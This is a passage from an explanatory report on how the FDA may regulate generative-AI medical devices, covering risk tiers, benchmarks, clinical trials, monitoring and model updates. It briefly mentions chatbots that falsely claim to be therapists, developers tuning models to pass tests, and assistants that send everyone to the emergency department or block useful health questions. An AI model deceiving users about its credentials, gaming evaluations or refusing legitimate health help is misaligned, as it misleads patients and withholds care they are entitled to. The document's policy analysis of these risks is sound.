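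The contradiction may result from how the FDA defines "GenAI-enabled." A device qualifies if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In UpDoc, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles the conversation, as the law firm Steptoe explains. But a patient might reasonably consider the conversation part of the product. UpDoc shows that a maker can get a language model through review by not letting it make the riskiest decision. The maker of a therapy chatbot can't easily do the same, because the conversation is the treatment.

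### How the FDA arrived at its discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use these devices should be accountable for them. Some asked whether the agency should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

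Outside groups also disagreed. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

At the committee's November 2025 meeting on mental health, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told members that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

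The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 with 26 questions for the public, though many people had expected draft guidance next. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and does not set out what evidence makers will need. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

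FDA guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years later.

### Two measures of risk

Because nobody can test everything a generative AI device might do, the FDA suggests using two measures of risk to decide how much evidence a device needs.

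One is how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on this scale:

- The device gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- It directs someone to act, such as by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
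- It acts entirely on its own.

The other measure is how much harm a wrong output could cause. A device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if both act with the same independence. Information alone can also be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the agency's examples: whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain and how to adjust insulin.

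Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this with the standard method for assessing device risk, which considers how likely harm is and how severe it would be. As a device becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more likely.

During a conversation, a chatbot can go from explaining what a drug does to telling the patient to stop taking it. The FDA therefore wants to assess realistic conversations, and it doesn't think that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction less directive. It would also count both too little caution and too much as errors, because an assistant that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm too.

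The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures but warns that the line between informing and directing isn't clear. If a small difference in classification brings a much larger regulatory burden, companies may design products to avoid the stricter classification rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that gathers information for a future appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. But the FDA has a good reason to consider who the user is, because in the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public failed to benefit from models that did very well when tested without users.

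### Benchmarks first, then clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" review, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. A maker would run benchmarks, similar to a doctor's exams, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, similar to supervised practice. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks could cover. The safety items are whether the product recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended use and admits uncertainty. The clinical items are medical knowledge, information gathering, calculation and communication. The FDA would also look at whether answers stay reliable when users reword a question and whether the product works equally well for different groups of people. Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, would need a further test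 of whether they plan and act safely.

This is a much broader exam than MedQA. The test of information gathering, for example, could expose a chatbot that gives home-care advice to a vomiting patient without asking about diabetes. The FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could run some tests and maintain the data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If those organizations kept the test questions private, companies would find it harder to tune their models to the test.

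The agency recognizes that benchmarks may miss problems that appear in real use, so it describes five ways to confirm their results. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure.

| Method | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The device responds to stored questions or records from real patients | How people would act on its answers |
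| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its output stays hidden from those involved | Whether its output would change the care |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Whether people who are ill would behave the same way |
| Clinician review | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Whether patients recover |
| Prospective study | Investigators follow people who use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

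The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study in every case. This is sensible for low-risk devices, but only a prospective study can show what happens to patients after they use the product. At Penda, AI Consult led to better-rated records but no clear benefit for patients, which suggests that clinician review alone is not enough.

The discussion paper also doesn't settle what a device has to achieve. The FDA suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the work of a typical clinician. These standards could lead to different decisions, since an assistant might do better than a typical clinician and still fall short of the panel. Lenz points out that the agency hasn't explained how makers should define what a generative AI device must do, which they need to know before they can set a pass mark.

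### Three products, three kinds of evidence

The FDA hasn't said what evidence it would require for each combination of independence and harm. The table suggests an answer for three products, assuming their makers market them for a medical use.

| Product | Independence | Possible harm | Evidence it might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health-information chatbot | Informs, but can start to direct | Slight for a rash, severe for chest pain | Benchmarks with long conversations, then a randomized study of what users decide |
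| Therapy chatbot for depression | Directs the user | Severe if it misses a crisis or delays other treatment | Randomized trial that measures symptoms and tracks self-harm |
| Agent that renews prescriptions | Acts, with or without supervision | Depends on the drug | Shadow deployment, then a supervised and randomized introduction |

The health-information chatbot is hard to classify because it covers so many subjects. Its maker could start with emergencies and check whether the chatbot recognizes them when a patient mentions the important symptom late. The maker would then need to test, as Bean and colleagues did, whether users make better decisions with the chatbot than with a search engine. These two tests would probably be enough to begin with for a chatbot that mostly answers minor questions, if the maker also tracked what happened to users after launch.

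A therapy chatbot for depression needs a trial before launch, because clinicians can't tell from a transcript whether a patient will feel better in two months. The comparison group should get something credible, such as a sham app or a workbook, instead of a place on a waitlist. Otsuka and Limbic have both run trials like this, so at least some companies can afford them. Neither trial was large enough to rule out a small increase in self-harm, so a chatbot's maker would have to keep counting cases after launch.

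Shadow deployment is more informative for the prescription agent than for a chatbot. The agent decides whether to renew a prescription, so investigators can compare its decision directly with a doctor's or pharmacist's, without having to guess how a patient would interpret it.

Even if the agent makes no serious errors in n renewals, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 renewals without a serious error, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 serious errors in a million renewals. That rate might be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a blood thinner. The maker could begin with low-risk drugs and have a pharmacist approve each renewal. It could also introduce the agent at randomly chosen clinics first, to see whether fewer patients run out of medication.

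### Monitoring after launch

The FDA suggests three ways to check a generative AI device once people are using it. The maker could rerun the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for shifts in performance as the users or the underlying model change. MedTech Dive reports that the maker would be responsible for these checks, though hospitals, insurers and others might have a role.

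These checks would catch a chatbot that started giving worse answers. They would be much less likely to catch one whose answers looked good but didn't help, or one that did harm despite sound content, as the online skills course may have done. So monitoring also needs to cover symptoms, hospital visits and deaths, at least for high-risk products.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch if makers do more monitoring afterwards. The FDA already has guidance on accepting uncertainty, and National Law Review lists the agency's reasons for doing so with "breakthrough" devices, which are for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions: earlier access may bring a larger benefit, patients may be more willing to take a risk, and makers can collect more data later. Lenz writes that, in practice, the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade.

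Unlike Germany's provisional listing, the FDA's three checks don't include a deadline for proof. The agency may also need new legal powers to enforce the checks.

### What respondents and researchers want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, clinicians and companies, and offered competing advice. The comments and the research literature contain four main positions.

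Some researchers want trials for high-risk uses. Raman and colleagues argue that models will need testing in conditions close to real use even as they improve. Their strongest reason is that a randomized trial can reveal a harm that nobody expected. The main drawback is time. The model in Penda's trial was out of date by the time the results appeared, and the trial was still too small to detect a modest benefit. This objection is stronger for tools that slightly improve routine care than for therapy chatbots, because investigators can measure a chatbot's effect on symptoms in a few hundred people.

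Others would license AI much as doctors are licensed. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed this in a medical journal. An AI tool would have to pass professional exams, work under expert clinicians and be recertified regularly. The FDA could run the system, or a new national board could certify tools and withdraw their certificates.

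The best argument for assessing an AI assistant's general competency is that nobody tests a doctor on every possible case either. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge, supervisors watch the doctor at work, and patients then trust the doctor with new problems. But a doctor who passes an exam has also spent years with patients, while a model can score very well on exam questions and do much worse in a conversation. A flaw in a popular model can also affect millions of people at once, far more than one doctor treats. The Chamber of Commerce similarly dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the term implies general, human-like ability, and it wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead.

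Supervision could also be difficult. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee, welcomed the proposal but told Craven that burnt-out clinicians can't realistically check everything an AI system produces.

Many companies favor a lighter review before launch and more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, argues that a trial tests one version of a product months before its release, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also warns that paying for evidence before it has revenue can bankrupt a company. Woebot's founder explained her company's closure similarly, but Pear spent far more on sales and administration than on research.

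The weakness of this position is that a company has less reason to look for problems with a product once it is selling. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she supports more monitoring. She said vendors should keep their products working well but don't always do so.

The Chamber also argues that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. In medicine, such delays can cost lives. People who can't find a therapist or live far from a clinic may have no good alternative while they wait for a trial to finish, and no one will count the harm they suffer.

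The size of that harm depends on whether the tool works, which the trial is often meant to find out. After Penda's trial, a useful benefit from AI Consult was still possible and a large harm was unlikely, so it would be hard to justify withholding such a cheap tool from everyone until a perfect trial was finished. The case for early release would be weaker for a tool with a real chance of killing people. Heart patients, for example, would have been safer if encainide and flecainide had reached them later.

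A regulator could combine these positions by requiring trials for therapy chatbots, allowing low-risk tools onto the market with monitoring, and using exams to reject the worst products in both groups.

### When the model changes

A maker may change its own software, or the company that supplies its language model may change the model without being asked. The FDA is considering what makers should do about such changes, from keeping a record to asking for permission first.

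Evidence gathered before a product changes still counts if the change is unlikely to alter how the product affects people. The FDA accepted trials of reSET's desktop version as evidence for the phone app because the content was equivalent. By the same reasoning, a trial of a therapy chatbot would still apply after its maker changed the color of a button or corrected a phone number. The trial would provide much weaker support after the maker replaced the language model, because the new model might respond differently to a user in distress. If the chatbot had been tested only on adults, the maker would need new evidence to offer it to teenagers, even if the software stayed the same.

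A maker can agree with the FDA on some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. The maker then doesn't need a new submission for each change. The FDA has accepted such plans since about 2020, and it cleared UpDoc with one, according to *K253281 UpDoc*, a page in an online device database.

For a therapy chatbot, a plan might allow the maker to replace the language model if the new version detects at least as many simulated crises as the version in the original trial and clinicians find no increase in harmful replies in a sample of conversations. The maker would then release the new version to a small share of users and restore the old one if those users' symptoms got worse. The plan could exclude extending the chatbot to new diagnoses or age groups.

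The maker also has to know when the model changes. Innolitics recommends negotiating with the supplier to keep a fixed version and get notice of updates. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially give the agency information such as their training data and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions but, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, would still have to prove that their products were safe and effective. Developers may see little reason to take part, and the FDA has asked what would make such a file useful.

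### Randomized rollout

A maker that plans to release an update anyway can use the release as a trial. The trial would be an A/B test like those software companies already run, but it would last for months and compare users' health.

Comparing two versions takes little extra work because the maker has already built both and has the users. It also avoids some problems of earlier trials. Users needn't know which version they have, so their expectations should be similar, and the results apply to the current model instead of one from two years ago.

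The number of users a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. By the same formula as for Penda's trial, a trial of a therapy app would need about 9,800 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recovery from 50% to 48%, and about 42,600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in hospital visits from 1.0% to 1.2%. Few prescription apps have had that many users, but a popular assistant could enroll them in a day.

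Collecting the outcomes is harder. An app records how long people use it, but not whether they went to the hospital. The maker would have to send questionnaires or, with users' permission, check medical records. If users of one version are less likely to reply, the comparison could mislead. Users should also be able to refuse to take part, and an independent group should be able to stop the rollout if one version seems to hurt people.

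Comparing a new version with an old one also can't show whether either is better than nothing. A maker can find this out when it first introduces the product, by offering it to randomly chosen clinics or regions before others. After that, the maker should keep some users on the version that did well in the original trial as long as it remains safe and available.

### Assistants that make no health claim

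Almost none of these proposals would apply to a general-purpose assistant sold for writing, coding and answering questions. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's authority, even though many people use them for mental health support.

Which AI tools the FDA regulates could still change. Crowell & Moring advises companies to reconsider whether patient-facing apps that give health information are really outside the FDA's rules, even if they describe the information as educational. This is cautious legal advice, not FDA policy. Covington notes that the agency's discussion paper didn't specify which generative AI functions count as devices.

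Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. Its policy director, Luis Gil Abinader, has a good case, because bad advice about insulin is just as dangerous from an assistant that makes no medical claim. But almost any general-purpose assistant can answer a question about insulin. If that alone made it a medical device, the FDA would have to review products that people use mostly for email and homework, and companies might respond by blocking health questions, including those their assistants now answer usefully.

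A narrower rule could cover health features that companies market separately, such as ChatGPT Health. It would not cover people who ask the same questions in an ordinary chat, but companies could study those conversations without waiting for a regulator. They could survey a sample of consenting users who had raised a health problem, ask what they did next and whether they got better, and compare the responses between versions of the assistant.
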